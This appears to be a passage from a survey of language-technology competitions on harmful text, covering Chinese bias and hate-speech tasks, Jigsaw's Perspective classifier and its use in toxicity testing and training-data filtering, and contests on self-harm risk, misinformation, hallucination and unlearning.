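The top three teams in the rewriting task scored within 0.001 of each other, and their scores are hard to interpret. The winner's official BLEU was 0.013, although the team had measured 0.286 on the validation data. The official scoring program and the team's own may have divided the text differently. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text only at spaces treats whole clauses as single words.

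The competition's leaderboard used only overlap scores, which would be a poor measure of whether a system had removed the bias even if they were correct. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had compared several versions of GPT-3. The largest, Davinci, made few changes and had a BLEU score of 0.776, while a much smaller version they had trained on the corpus scored 0.359. But human raters found the smaller model's sentences more coherent (6.32 against 5.25) and less biased (0.69 against 0.96).

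### How the winning team did it

*Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the ZZU-NLP team from Zhengzhou University adapted Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open language model.

For detection, the model reasoned in three steps. It first identified the group in the sentence and what the sentence attributed to that group, such as low pay to women. Then it judged whether that description was biased. Finally, it decided whether the sentence supported or opposed the biased claim. The last step matters because a sentence that criticises a stereotype usually has to mention it. For classification, the model considered each of the three classes separately and gave a reason before answering.

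For rewriting, the team used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The human version was the better answer. GPT-4 produced the worse one, which kept the bias, distorted the meaning or did both. If *g* is the good version and *b* the bad one, the training minimises:

loss = −ln σ(β[ln(π(*g*)/π₀(*g*)) − ln(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*))])

π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a version, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives to it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may depart from the reference. The loss falls when the good version becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

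| System, on the validation data | Detection | Classification | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.259 |
| The winning method | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.286 |

Ordinary training on the labelled sentences improved detection only a little, while the reasoning steps raised the score from 0.72 to 0.87. Cheng and colleagues examined 50 classification errors and concluded that stereotyped descriptions were the hardest class because they accounted for 38% of the errors. But that class also accounts for 38% of the labels in the corpus, and the other two classes' shares of errors and labels are almost as close. The errors therefore don't show that any class was harder than the others.

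### Hate speech in four parts

In the CCL task, systems had to extract the target and the argument (what the writer says about the target) from a post, and identify the group under attack and whether the statement was hateful. The group categories were gender, race, region, LGBTQ people and others. *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 10* (Lu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of the 8,029 posts, collected from Zhihu and the forum site Tieba, were hateful.

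CCL25-Eval Task 10 counts an attack as hate only if it targets a group. "No one will ever like you, you idiot" has a target ("you") and an argument ("idiot"), but its official label is "non-hate". *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10* (2025) includes the same rule in a prompt to its model. OffensEval's annotators would have labelled this post offensive and aimed at an individual. A post describing gay people as a high-risk group for HIV is hateful under the CCL scheme, even though it contains no insult.

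One example shows a form of coded abuse particular to Chinese writing. The writer says they hate 默, which means "silence". The character combines 黑 ("black") and 犬 ("dog"), and users write it as a slur for Black people. The annotators noted the hidden words next to the target and labelled the post as racist. English speakers also disguise slurs, for instance with the misspellings that HateCheck tests, but a misspelling usually resembles the original word. The CCL scheme has no label for coded language, so the leaderboard can't show how well systems understood it. The dataset's creators also discarded posts with vague targets, which probably removed some of the most indirect abuse.

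The official score was the average of two F1 scores. For a "hard" match, all four parts had to be identical to the official answer. For a "soft" match, the group and the verdict had to be identical, but the target and the argument each needed only a similarity above 50%:

similarity = 2*M* / (length of prediction + length of official answer)

*M* is the number of characters the two share in the same order. If the official argument has six characters and a system returns four of them, the similarity is 2 × 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.8, which is enough for a soft match but not a hard one.

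More than 300 teams registered and 100 submitted valid results. After the first round, the organisers found that some teams had trained on ToxiCN, the older dataset that the test posts came from, and banned its use in the final. ShanghaiTech University's team, which had led the first round with a score of 0.391, came seventh in the final with 0.350, while a team from East China Normal University rose from eighth to first with 0.364. Lu and colleagues don't say which teams had used the older data.

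The winner's hard score was 0.254 and its soft score 0.474, so systems lost many points by not marking the exact words. In an abstract published by CCL (2025), the second-placed team reports an average of 37.5 out of 100 for its system, 35.4 for the same small Qwen model with ordinary training, and 15.6 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o could have recognised most of the hate speech and still scored low, because a system that recognises hatred but marks the wrong words gets no credit. Training on the task's examples also teaches a model where annotators tend to begin and end a passage.

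### Groups, politics and repair

The Chinese-language competitions differ most clearly from the English-language ones in covering region as a target. Region has its own class in both CDial-Bias and the CCL data, where it is a more frequent target than race. HatEval and EDOS did not cover it, and it was not among the identities in Jigsaw's 2019 score. Occupation, one of the four topics in CDial-Bias, is similarly rare elsewhere.

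None of the three Chinese tasks has a class for political groups. OffensEval's original definition of a group included political affiliation, and the Italian HaSpeeDe organisers made politics a topic in 2023. But HatEval had no political class either, so the omission alone is weak evidence of official influence.

The NLPCC organisers went further than most by asking systems to rewrite harmful text as well as detect it. HatEval, OffensEval and EDOS only required systems to label posts. TextDetox and the Polish task on inclusive language required rewriting, but the NLPCC organisers combined all three steps on one corpus.

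### Official categories

China's interim measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to prevent discrimination on eight grounds. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee lists the same grounds among its safety risks. The table compares these grounds with the competitions' classes, with a dash where a ground has no class of its own.

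| Ground | Official list | NLPCC 2022 | NLPCC 2025 | CCL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity or race | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Gender | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Region | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Occupation | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Belief | Yes | – | – | – |
| Nationality | Yes | – | – | – |
| Age | Yes | – | – | – |
| Health | Yes | – | – | – |
| Sexual orientation | – | – | – | Yes |

All four topics of the 2022 task are on the official list, but the measures came a year later, so they can't be why those topics were chosen. CORGI-PM also predates the measures. Lu and colleagues do cite a law on administrative penalties and the regulations on internet information services as prohibiting hate speech, and say that detection has attracted attention as a result. This is evidence that the law helped motivate the task, but not that it determined the classes. Their class for LGBTQ people has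 no counterpart among the eight grounds.

The technical document also covers political content, such as incitement to subvert state power. The three competitions did not measure this.

### Work since the 2025 tasks

Researchers have also built broader tests outside the competitions. *McBE* (2025) tests language models themselves for bias, using 4,077 items in 12 categories. All the models tested showed some bias.

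NLPCC's 2026 programme included a task on detecting machine-written text. NLP2CT's *NLPCC 2026 Share Task 6* lists disinformation and harmful content among the reasons for the task, but systems have to determine who or what wrote a text, not whether it is harmful. The CCL scheme is still used for hate speech. *SPAR-Hate* (2026) applies it to Chinese posts and a similar scheme to English posts, but only the Chinese version requires a system to name the group under attack.

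## How competition data entered the training and testing of language models

Researchers reuse competition data long after a contest ends, and some have used it to develop language models. Jigsaw's material spread furthest, partly from the Kaggle contests and partly through the Perspective classifier, which Jigsaw launched ten months before the first contest.

### Wikipedia comments and the launch of Perspective

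*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes a project in which the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw had crowdworkers label 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. At least ten people judged each comment. Only 0.9% of randomly chosen comments contained a personal attack, so the researchers added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. Of these added comments, 16.9% were attacks.

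The crowdworkers judged whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, not whether it was toxic. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement.

Researchers trained some classifiers on the annotators' majority verdict and others on the share of annotators who saw an attack in a comment. Training on shares gave slightly better predictions even of the majority verdict (an AUC of 0.966 against 0.959 for the best type of model). Jigsaw still used majority labels for the Wikipedia comments in its 2018 contest, according to TensorFlow.

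Perspective opened on 23 February 2017 as an API, which lets other programs send it text and get back a score. Fortune (2017) reported that the New York Times and Wikipedia had already worked with it for months. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, describes a tool for publishers, who could use the scores to pick out comments for moderators or to warn people as they typed. Moderators at the Times were reviewing about 11,000 comments a day, and the newspaper allowed comments on only about 10% of its articles.

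The training comments came from the Times, Wikipedia and unnamed partners, and panels of ten people had rated them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?* Nieman Lab's launch report already gives Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, so the contests passed on an existing definition to thousands of teams, along with about two million labelled comments.

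### Detoxify

According to *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, a Scientific American article by three members of the company Unitary, critics of Perspective disliked its false alarms about identity terms and its single score. A single score didn't suit sites that wanted to catch threats but allow profanity. Jigsaw then invited developers to train their own systems in the Kaggle contests, the first of which had separate labels for threats and obscenity.

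The Unitary team found that nobody had publicly released a trained model from the contests. The team borrowed ideas from the best entries, trained one model for each of the first three contests and released the models as a free package called Detoxify. These single models came close to the winners' large ensembles, scoring 0.986 against 0.989 on the 2018 contest and 0.936 against 0.947 on the 2019 contest.

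Detoxify also shows that a system trained on this data can rely heavily on a single word. It gave "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.7%, which fell to 0.05% when the team removed "stupid". The sentence insults nobody and is unlikely to make anyone leave a discussion. Unitary's page lists 74,822 downloads in one month for the model trained on the 2019 data, though automated programs may account for many of them.

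### Uses of Perspective in 241 papers

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. One of the researchers sorted the papers by hand. As a check, they also had a language model sort most of the papers, and its labels for the type of use matched the researcher's in 80% of cases.

| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
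| A baseline to compare with other detectors | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

Perspective's errors are visible when researchers compare it with other detectors, but they become part of the finding when researchers use it to measure something else. Hartmann and colleagues object that many papers used the toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility, which are concepts distinct from toxicity. They cite a study of tweets from the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

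Another 168 papers were excluded after their full text was checked, most of which had used data from Jigsaw's Kaggle contests but not Perspective. The contest data therefore had considerable influence apart from Perspective. The search was not designed to find such papers, so there are probably many more.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Perspective became a standard test for language models largely through a collection of 100,000 sentences. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, wanted to know how often a model produces toxic text when it continues a sentence from the web. They scored sentences with Perspective and chose 25,000 from each quarter of its scale from 0 to 1. They then cut every sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, which Perspective scored as well. If *s*₁ to *s*₂₅ are the scores for one prompt,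 the two measures are:

expected maximum toxicity = average over all prompts of max(*s*₁, …, *s*₂₅)

toxicity probability = share of prompts for which max(*s*₁, …, *s*₂₅) ≥ 0.5

GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 87% of toxic prompts and 50% of non-toxic ones. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, only 2.7% of single continuations would have been toxic (1 − 0.5^(1/25)). That is still a lot for a commercial product. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model that used the same prompts, describes even one toxic suggestion in 100 as very problematic.

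Three of the researchers checked Perspective against their own judgment and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. Jigsaw had trained Perspective on comments by people, so its worse performance on machine-written text is unsurprising.

There is also a problem with the threshold of 0.5. Gehman and colleagues interpreted the score as the probability that a text is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, however, Jigsaw had adjusted the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If a text has the score *s* and toxic texts make up a share *p* of the collection it comes from, the probability that it is toxic is:

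*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)]

If 1% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.5 has a 1% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has about an 8% chance. This assumes that the texts otherwise resemble those Jigsaw used for the adjustment. Researchers can still compare two models at the same threshold, but they can't treat the results as actual rates of toxicity.

HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University that compares language models on dozens of tests, adopted 1,000 of the prompts. Each model writes five continuations per prompt, and the main measure is the share that Perspective scores as toxic.

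### Filtering the training text

Developers can also use a toxicity classifier before training to remove the documents it flags. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested this at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and three more on versions of C4 that excluded documents Perspective scored above a threshold.

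They also tried filtering the first model's output. A separate classifier checked up to four continuations and returned the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none was low enough. The table shows how often Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations from each version as toxic.

| Version | Training documents kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
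| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Documents above 0.2 removed | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Documents above 0.1 removed | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Documents above 0.05 removed | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter only | 100% | 5% | 31% |

The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, although only 0.6% of C4 had a score of 0.5 or more. The model trained on the remaining documents predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy on a standard prediction test was 34.9%, compared with 50.1% without filtering. Training on less text may have contributed to the worse results, but the researchers saw no signs of overfitting.

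People then rated a sample of the continuations and, like Perspective, generally rated the filtered models as less toxic. But when the filtering was strong, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

When filtering leads a model to write fewer toxic texts, false alarms make up a larger share of the texts Perspective flags, even if Perspective is as accurate as before. Precision falls in the same way on a site where hatred is rare. Once a model's scores are low, lowering them further may therefore mainly remove harmless text.

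The output filter reduced toxicity much more than removing training documents did, at least as measured by Perspective. Welbl and colleagues deliberately used a different classifier for the filter so that Perspective would not both filter the outputs and score them. But that classifier was only partly independent of Perspective, because they trained it on comments from Jigsaw's 2019 contest, which annotators had labelled under the same definition of toxicity.

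### Minority dialects and identity terms

Welbl's team also checked whether language models pick up toxicity classifiers' bias against African American English (AAE) through filtering. They compared how well the models predicted tweets in AAE and in English typical of white Americans. Filtering made both kinds of tweet harder to predict, but the effect was larger for AAE, which the unfiltered model already predicted less well. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about actresses than for text about male actors.

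When the researchers used tweets as prompts, Perspective's scores differed from people's ratings. After the strictest filtering, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of the others. Human raters found almost no toxicity in either case, with average ratings of 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for the others on a scale from 0 to 1. Each sample had only 100 continuations, so there could still be a small difference in how toxic people would find the two groups.

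Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, used the contest data more directly. They took GPT-2 and applied four methods of detoxification, all of which learned from the comments in Jigsaw's 2019 contest. One continued the model's training on non-toxic comments, for example, and another steered the model away from toxic words while it was writing. The researchers then measured perplexity:

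perplexity = exp(−average log-probability the model gives to each word)

A perplexity of 50 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely words. The steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity terms.

The researchers tested African American English (AAE) using pairs of tweets with the same content in both dialects, so differences in topic can't explain the result. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions. With one detoxification method at its strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high. That is an extreme case, but when crowdworkers compared continuations from the original and detoxified models, the detoxified ones also did worse on AAE prompts, especially at keeping to the topic.

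Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, which associate African American English and identity terms with toxicity. This is plausible, since Jigsaw had found the same association in its own data. But Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with less biased labels, so their explanation remains an inference.

### The same texts with new scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and didn't always announce it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts with a toxic score fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% drop, though their counts give 46%. The number of full sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

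Pozzobon's team also rescored the continuations of all 37 models in HELM. The main toxicity measure changed for only 13 models, but this led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place because its share of toxic continuations fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had nearly equal results, so small changes reordered them. The least toxic models, mostly from Cohere, where the team worked, hardly moved.

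HELM had been running for only about six months. Another example was a detoxification method that other researchers had published a few months earlier. Its expected maximum toxicity was 33.2% in their paper but 23.6% when the same texts were rescored. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with the published figure would have seen an improvement caused by changes to Perspective.

The newer scores may well have been more accurate, since older versions flagged a lot of harmless text. But researchers could no longer compare results from different dates. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing model outputs with the date of scoring, and always rescoring older outputs before comparing them with new ones.

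### The argument about circular evaluation

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the field used Perspective at too many stages. Researchers labelled training data with its scores, trained models on those labels and then used Perspective again to grade the models. An error in Perspective could therefore make a model look better. Suppose Perspective gives high toxicity scores to harmless text about gay people. A developer who filters training data with it removes much of that text. The resulting model writes about gay people less often, so Perspective gives its output lower toxicity scores.

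In their view, such errors become invisible because the tool that causes them is also used to grade the results, but this is true only if nobody checks the results in another way. Welbl's team used Perspective for both filtering and grading, and their human raters exposed the false alarms. The argument therefore supports including human judgments more than it supports discarding every result obtained with Perspective.

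It is also unclear how often researchers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. Hartmann's survey assigned each paper a single use, so it doesn't show how many of the 29 papers on filtering also used Perspective for grading. The position paper *Bye Bye Perspective API* acknowledges that its claims about this cycle depend on qualitative evidence and the literature search. It cites Xu's study for the claim that filtering with Perspective removes minority language from training data, but Xu's team neither removed documents before a model's initial training nor used Perspective to detoxify the models. Welbl's experiment is better evidence for that claim.

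### The case for Perspective

Without Perspective, researchers would often have had no practical way to measure toxicity. Gehman's team used it to score at least 80 gigabytes of text, far more than people could have read. Perspective was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day.

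Jigsaw also published more about its system than most companies did, including the problem with identity terms, and then ran a public contest on reducing it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's faults are well known partly because of this openness, and that competitors with fewer documented faults are not necessarily better. On the random tweets in *HateDay*, Perspective detected hate speech more reliably than academic models, but still did so poorly. This favorable comparison comes from one of Perspective's critics, since Manuel Tonneau, the lead author of *HateDay*, also worked on Hartmann's paper.

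Its performance varied widely between languages. Hartmann's paper cites a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### Closure and replacements

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this type. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another service and has named no successor, though it mentions that other tools have drawn on Perspective's capabilities.

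Hartmann's team used the remaining time to score 77 datasets, including those from HatEval and EDOS, and published scores for 5.9 million texts. They also asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines. The scores record how Perspective rated these texts in mid-2026, but nobody can use them to rate new texts.

Several types of tool can take over some of Perspective's work. Detoxify still runs on a user's own computer, so its scores can't change without notice, but it covers only seven languages and retains the contests' definition of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories. Like Perspective, it is under one company's control, and OpenAI can replace the underlying model without changing the name that users call.

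Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that check text against a written policy. Users can download them and write the policy themselves, so a forum for cancer patients and a forum for gamers can have different rules. General-purpose language models can do the same job as "judges" when given instructions and a text to rate. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion of a Perspective plugin for the forum software Discourse, commenters recommend this approach because each community can adapt it.

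This flexibility makes results harder to compare. Two research teams may both report "toxicity" from the same guard model after giving it different policies. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish their instructions and settings, and to prefer downloadable models with clear version numbers. Researchers will be able to compare older language models with new ones only if developers kept the texts the older models generated, so that a new tool can score them. Perspective's scores alone are not enough to put an older model and a new one on the same scale.

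## Which harms received competitions and which did not

Organisers ran dozens of competitions on insults and hate speech but few or none on some other harms. The table groups competitions up to 2026 by the harm they addressed. It lists only examples, so a dash doesn't mean that a series never ran such a task.

| Harm | SemEval | CLEF | Other series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit abuse | HatEval, OffensEval | EXIST, TextDetox | AMI and HaSpeeDe (EVALITA), HASOC (FIRE), Jigsaw (Kaggle) |
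| Implicit abuse | EDOS, in part | EXIST, in part | TRAC; HASOC 2022 (FIRE) |
| Harassment over time | – | PAN 2021, in part | – |
| Self-harm risk | – | eRisk | CLPsych 2019 |
| Misinformation | RumourEval; claim retrieval (2025) | CheckThat! | UrduFake (FIRE) |
| Polarisation | Task 9 (2026) | – | – |
| Stereotypes | MAMI | PAN 2022 | GSI:detect (EVALITA); NLPCC 2022 and 2025 |
| Unfair allocation | – | – | – |
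| Privacy | Task 4 (2025) | – | Personal data in essays (Kaggle, 2024) |
| False statements by models | SHROOM, Mu-SHROOM | ELOQUENT 2024 | SHROOM-CAP, SHROOM-Visions |
| Dangerous assistance | – | – | ArGuard (ArabicNLP); contests in attacking models |

PAN is a CLEF lab on authorship and text forensics. CLPsych is a workshop on language and clinical psychology, and its 2019 task was about suicide risk. RumourEval dealt with rumours on social media, and UrduFake with fake news in Urdu.

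### What the well-covered harms share

An annotator can usually recognise an insult or a crude stereotype from one short text. Organisers could collect such texts from public posts and record each judgment with just a class label. This made contests on these harms fairly cheap to run.

The tools that came out of this work had the same limits. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective, like most classifiers of its time, scored short texts without information about the sender, recipient, or conversation. It systematically missed implicit hate speech, which often depends on background knowledge.

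Public data also made later research easier. Wong (2024), in *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, reviewed 48 hate speech detection systems, 25 of which used data that was in a public catalogue of datasets or had been part of a shared task. This led to little use outside research. The field's most cited paper, on the 2017 Twitter dataset by Thomas Davidson and colleagues, had 2,861 citations on Google Scholar but only two in a large database of policy documents.

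Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a competition, because somebody also has to be interested enough to propose one. Polarisation meets all of them about as well as hate speech does, yet SemEval had no task on it until 2026.

### Self-harm risk and misinformation

Two CLEF labs addressed harms that a single text doesn't reveal. One of them, eRisk, began in 2017 and focuses on detecting early signs of mental health problems. Its editions from 2019 to 2021 included self-harm. Systems receive Reddit users' posts in chronological order and must decide when there is enough evidence to raise an alert.

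The lab's original measure, ERDE, charges systems for delay. If a system correctly raises an alert after *k* posts, and *o* is the number of posts at which delay becomes costly, then:

cost = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(*k* − *o*))

The penalty for missing a user at risk is 1. The penalty for a false alarm is smaller, and the organisers base it on the share of users at risk. A correct alert is also penalised if it comes late. With *o* set to 50, the penalty is almost 0 after 40 posts, 0.5 after 50 and almost 1 after 60. A correct alert after 60 posts therefore scores hardly better than missing the user, which seems too harsh. Later editions added other measures of speed.

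The depression data also has a weakness, because the organisers looked for users who had written that they had a diagnosis. People who never mention their illness in public may write differently, and they may be the ones who get no other help.

The CheckThat! lab has run shared tasks on misinformation since 2018. A text alone rarely shows whether a claim is false, so the organisers divided the work of a fact-checker into steps. In the first edition, systems ranked sentences from political debates by how much they deserved checking, and then judged whether claims were true. Later editions added tasks such as finding earlier fact-checks of the same claim. Ranking sentences needs only the text, which made it easy to turn into a contest, but a high score on that task does not show that a system can check the claims it picks out. In 2026 the lab asked for whole fact-checking articles, which is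 much closer to a fact-checker's job.

### Harassment by many accounts

Suppose 300 accounts each send a journalist one message on the same day, asking whether she is ashamed of herself. Few annotators would call any one of these messages abusive, but receiving all of them could drive her off the platform. A classifier that scores messages one at a time would probably flag none of them.

A contest on detecting harassment campaigns would need cases that each contain all the messages one person received over some period, rather than a single post. Each case would include the times, the sender accounts, and a judgment from the target or a trained investigator. The contest would also need comparison cases, such as a politician who receives thousands of angry but legitimate messages after a scandal. Systems could read the messages in order, as in eRisk. The score could be the share of campaigns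 they detect within the first 50 messages while raising no more than one false alarm per 1,000 people.

Such data is hard to get. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access for researchers in 2023, and platforms do not share the most useful evidence, such as signs that one person controls several accounts. Removing names would hardly protect the targets, because a well-known campaign is easy to recognise from its messages.

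Sample size is a less obvious problem. A collection of 10,000 messages may contain only 20 campaigns, and each campaign counts as one example when measuring how well a system detects campaigns. If a system detected 16 of the 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%, so a leaderboard based on so few cases would mostly rank teams by luck.

PAN's 2021 task came closest to measuring harassment that builds up across many messages. Systems read 200 tweets from an account and decided whether its owner spread hate speech. That can identify a persistent abuser, but it would miss 300 people who each sent one message to the same target. HASOC's later tasks included the conversation around a post, but not everything else the post's target had received.

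### Unfair allocation

Unfair allocation is the "allocational harm" that Blodgett and colleagues found researchers often mentioning and seldom measuring. A contest could give systems a set of job applications and have them choose whom to invite to an interview. The organisers would need to know which applicants were qualified and which group each belonged to. They could then calculate:

gap = |share of qualified women invited − share of qualified men invited|

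If a system invites 60 of 100 qualified men and 45 of 100 qualified women, the gap between the invitation rates is 0.15. A system that rejects everyone has a gap of zero, so the score would also have to reward good choices.

A contest outside language research has already combined accuracy and fairness in one score. In 2021 the US National Institute of Justice had teams predict which people on parole would be arrested again. For some of the prizes, it multiplied accuracy (1 minus the prediction error) by 1 minus the difference in false-alarm rates between Black and white people. Under this rule, a system with an error of 0.20 and a difference of 0.15 scores 0.68 and ranks below a system with an error of 0.22 and a difference of 0.02, which scores 0.76.

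The main difficulty with hiring is the labels. Past decisions may themselves have been unfair, and employers don't know how well the people they rejected would have performed. Applications are also confidential, and many employers don't record ethnicity.

A simpler contest could avoid most of this. Organisers could write pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores, much as the SemEval-2018 organisers did with sentences about emotions. They wouldn't need real applicants or a judgment about who was qualified. This has been technically possible in recent years, so missing data can't fully explain why language researchers have lacked such a contest. But it would measure only a system's recommendations, which a recruiter might ignore or follow blindly.

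### Hallucination contests

From 2024, SemEval's organisers paid more attention to what language models write. The SHROOM series is about hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source.

| Edition | Material | Required output | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHROOM, 2024 | Translations, paraphrases and definitions in English | Hallucination or not | Accuracy of 0.847 and 0.813 in two tracks |
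| Mu-SHROOM, 2025 | Answers to factual questions in 14 languages | The unsupported words | Overlap from 0.53 (Spanish) to 0.78 (Italian) |
| SHROOM-Visions, 2026 | Answers about images in four languages | The false words and the type of error | Average overlap of 0.51 |

*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition, in which five people judged whether each of 4,000 outputs contained only information that a reference text supported. They split three to two on about 30% of the items. A system that guessed on these items and got all the rest right would have an expected accuracy of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, almost exactly the winning score. Teams in the second track also had access to the model that produced each output, but they did no better.

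After earlier contests on abusive language, this one covered false statements by models. Mickus and colleagues removed profanity from the outputs before annotation, so the contest couldn't show whether the false statements were also abusive.

Mu-SHROOM's organisers wrote questions that a Wikipedia page could answer and collected replies from 38 models, according to Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*. Annotators marked the passages that Wikipedia didn't support. The ranking used:

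overlap = characters marked by both / characters marked by either

If the official passage has 10 characters and a system marks 12, of which 8 are correct, the overlap is 8/14, or 0.57. Italian had the best score and the highest agreement between annotators (0.87 on a similar scale, compared with 0.51 for Spanish and 0.49 for English). Spanish and English had more annotators per answer, which lowers this kind of agreement, but Vázquez and colleagues say that can't explain all the difference.

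Mu-SHROOM's organisers picked model answers that seemed to contain errors, so the task's data can't show how often models hallucinate. HatEval's data similarly can't show how common hate speech is.

The series turned to images after an edition on scientific text, described in *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025). *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a benchmark made from the errors of particular models loses its value once newer models replace them. People therefore wrote 1,600 false answers to add to the real model output in the test set. Systems had to find each error and classify it as an invention, a wrong description, a misreading of text in the image, a miscount or something else.

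The results were modest, and the rankings were unstable. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the English test set at random, the leading team's rank varied from 1st to 10th. Systems also tended to mark too little. They marked nothing in 31% to 46% of the answers, depending on the language, although annotators had found no error in only 16% to 26%. The overlap scores of the last two editions aren't comparable, because a character counted as false in 2025 if most annotators marked it and in 2026 if any did.

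The series made false statements by models a measurable harm, which the earlier contests on abuse had not done. Its scores measure how false an answer is, but not how much damage it could do. Under the 2026 scheme, for example, misreading the dose on a medicine bottle is the same type of error as misreading the name of a café.

### Unlearning and detoxification

SemEval-2025 Task 4 dealt with information that a model should not have learned. Participants worked on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain texts, without retraining it from scratch. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a participant's paper, describes the task's three kinds of text: long invented documents, short biographies with personal data, and real documents from a model's training data. Participants had to make the model forget half of the texts and retain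 the other half.

The organisers scored each model on three tests: whether it still repeated the texts or answered questions about them, whether an outsider could tell that a text had been in the training data, and whether the model still did well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The overall score was the average of the three results.

*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes the system that came second of 26. It scored 0.944 on forgetting and retaining the right texts but only 0.487 overall, so its other two scores must have averaged about 0.26. The team argued that the measures were not enough to show that unlearning had succeeded. The organisers' paper, *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), reports that most systems struggled to forget completely while remaining useful. The organisers used models with 1 and 7 billion parameters because most participants had limited computing power,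 and the results may not hold for larger models.

This task widened the range of harms, since a leak of personal data has little in common with abuse. Kaggle's 2024 privacy contest instead had systems find names, addresses and similar details in student essays. Its scoring weighted recall as five times as important as precision, presumably because missing a child's address is worse than hiding a harmless word.

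In TextDetox, systems addressed a familiar harm in a different way, by rewriting rude messages politely. The competition covered nine languages in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The automatic score in 2024 multiplied three values: how non-toxic the new text was, how well it kept the meaning, and how closely it matched a human rewrite. A system that copied the message unchanged would do well on meaning but badly on toxicity, so its overall score would be low. Human ratings decided the final ranking. The SmurfCat team came first by the automatic score, with 0.52, and second in the human ratings, with 0.74.

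The organisers chose messages that contained rude words but also had some neutral content worth keeping. "Immigrants are vermin" would be a poor example for this task because removing the hatred would leave no neutral content.

### Safety datasets from outside the contests

Most datasets for testing the safety of language models came from outside shared tasks and competitions. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024.

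| Main purpose | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Several aspects of safety | 53 |
| Bias | 33 |
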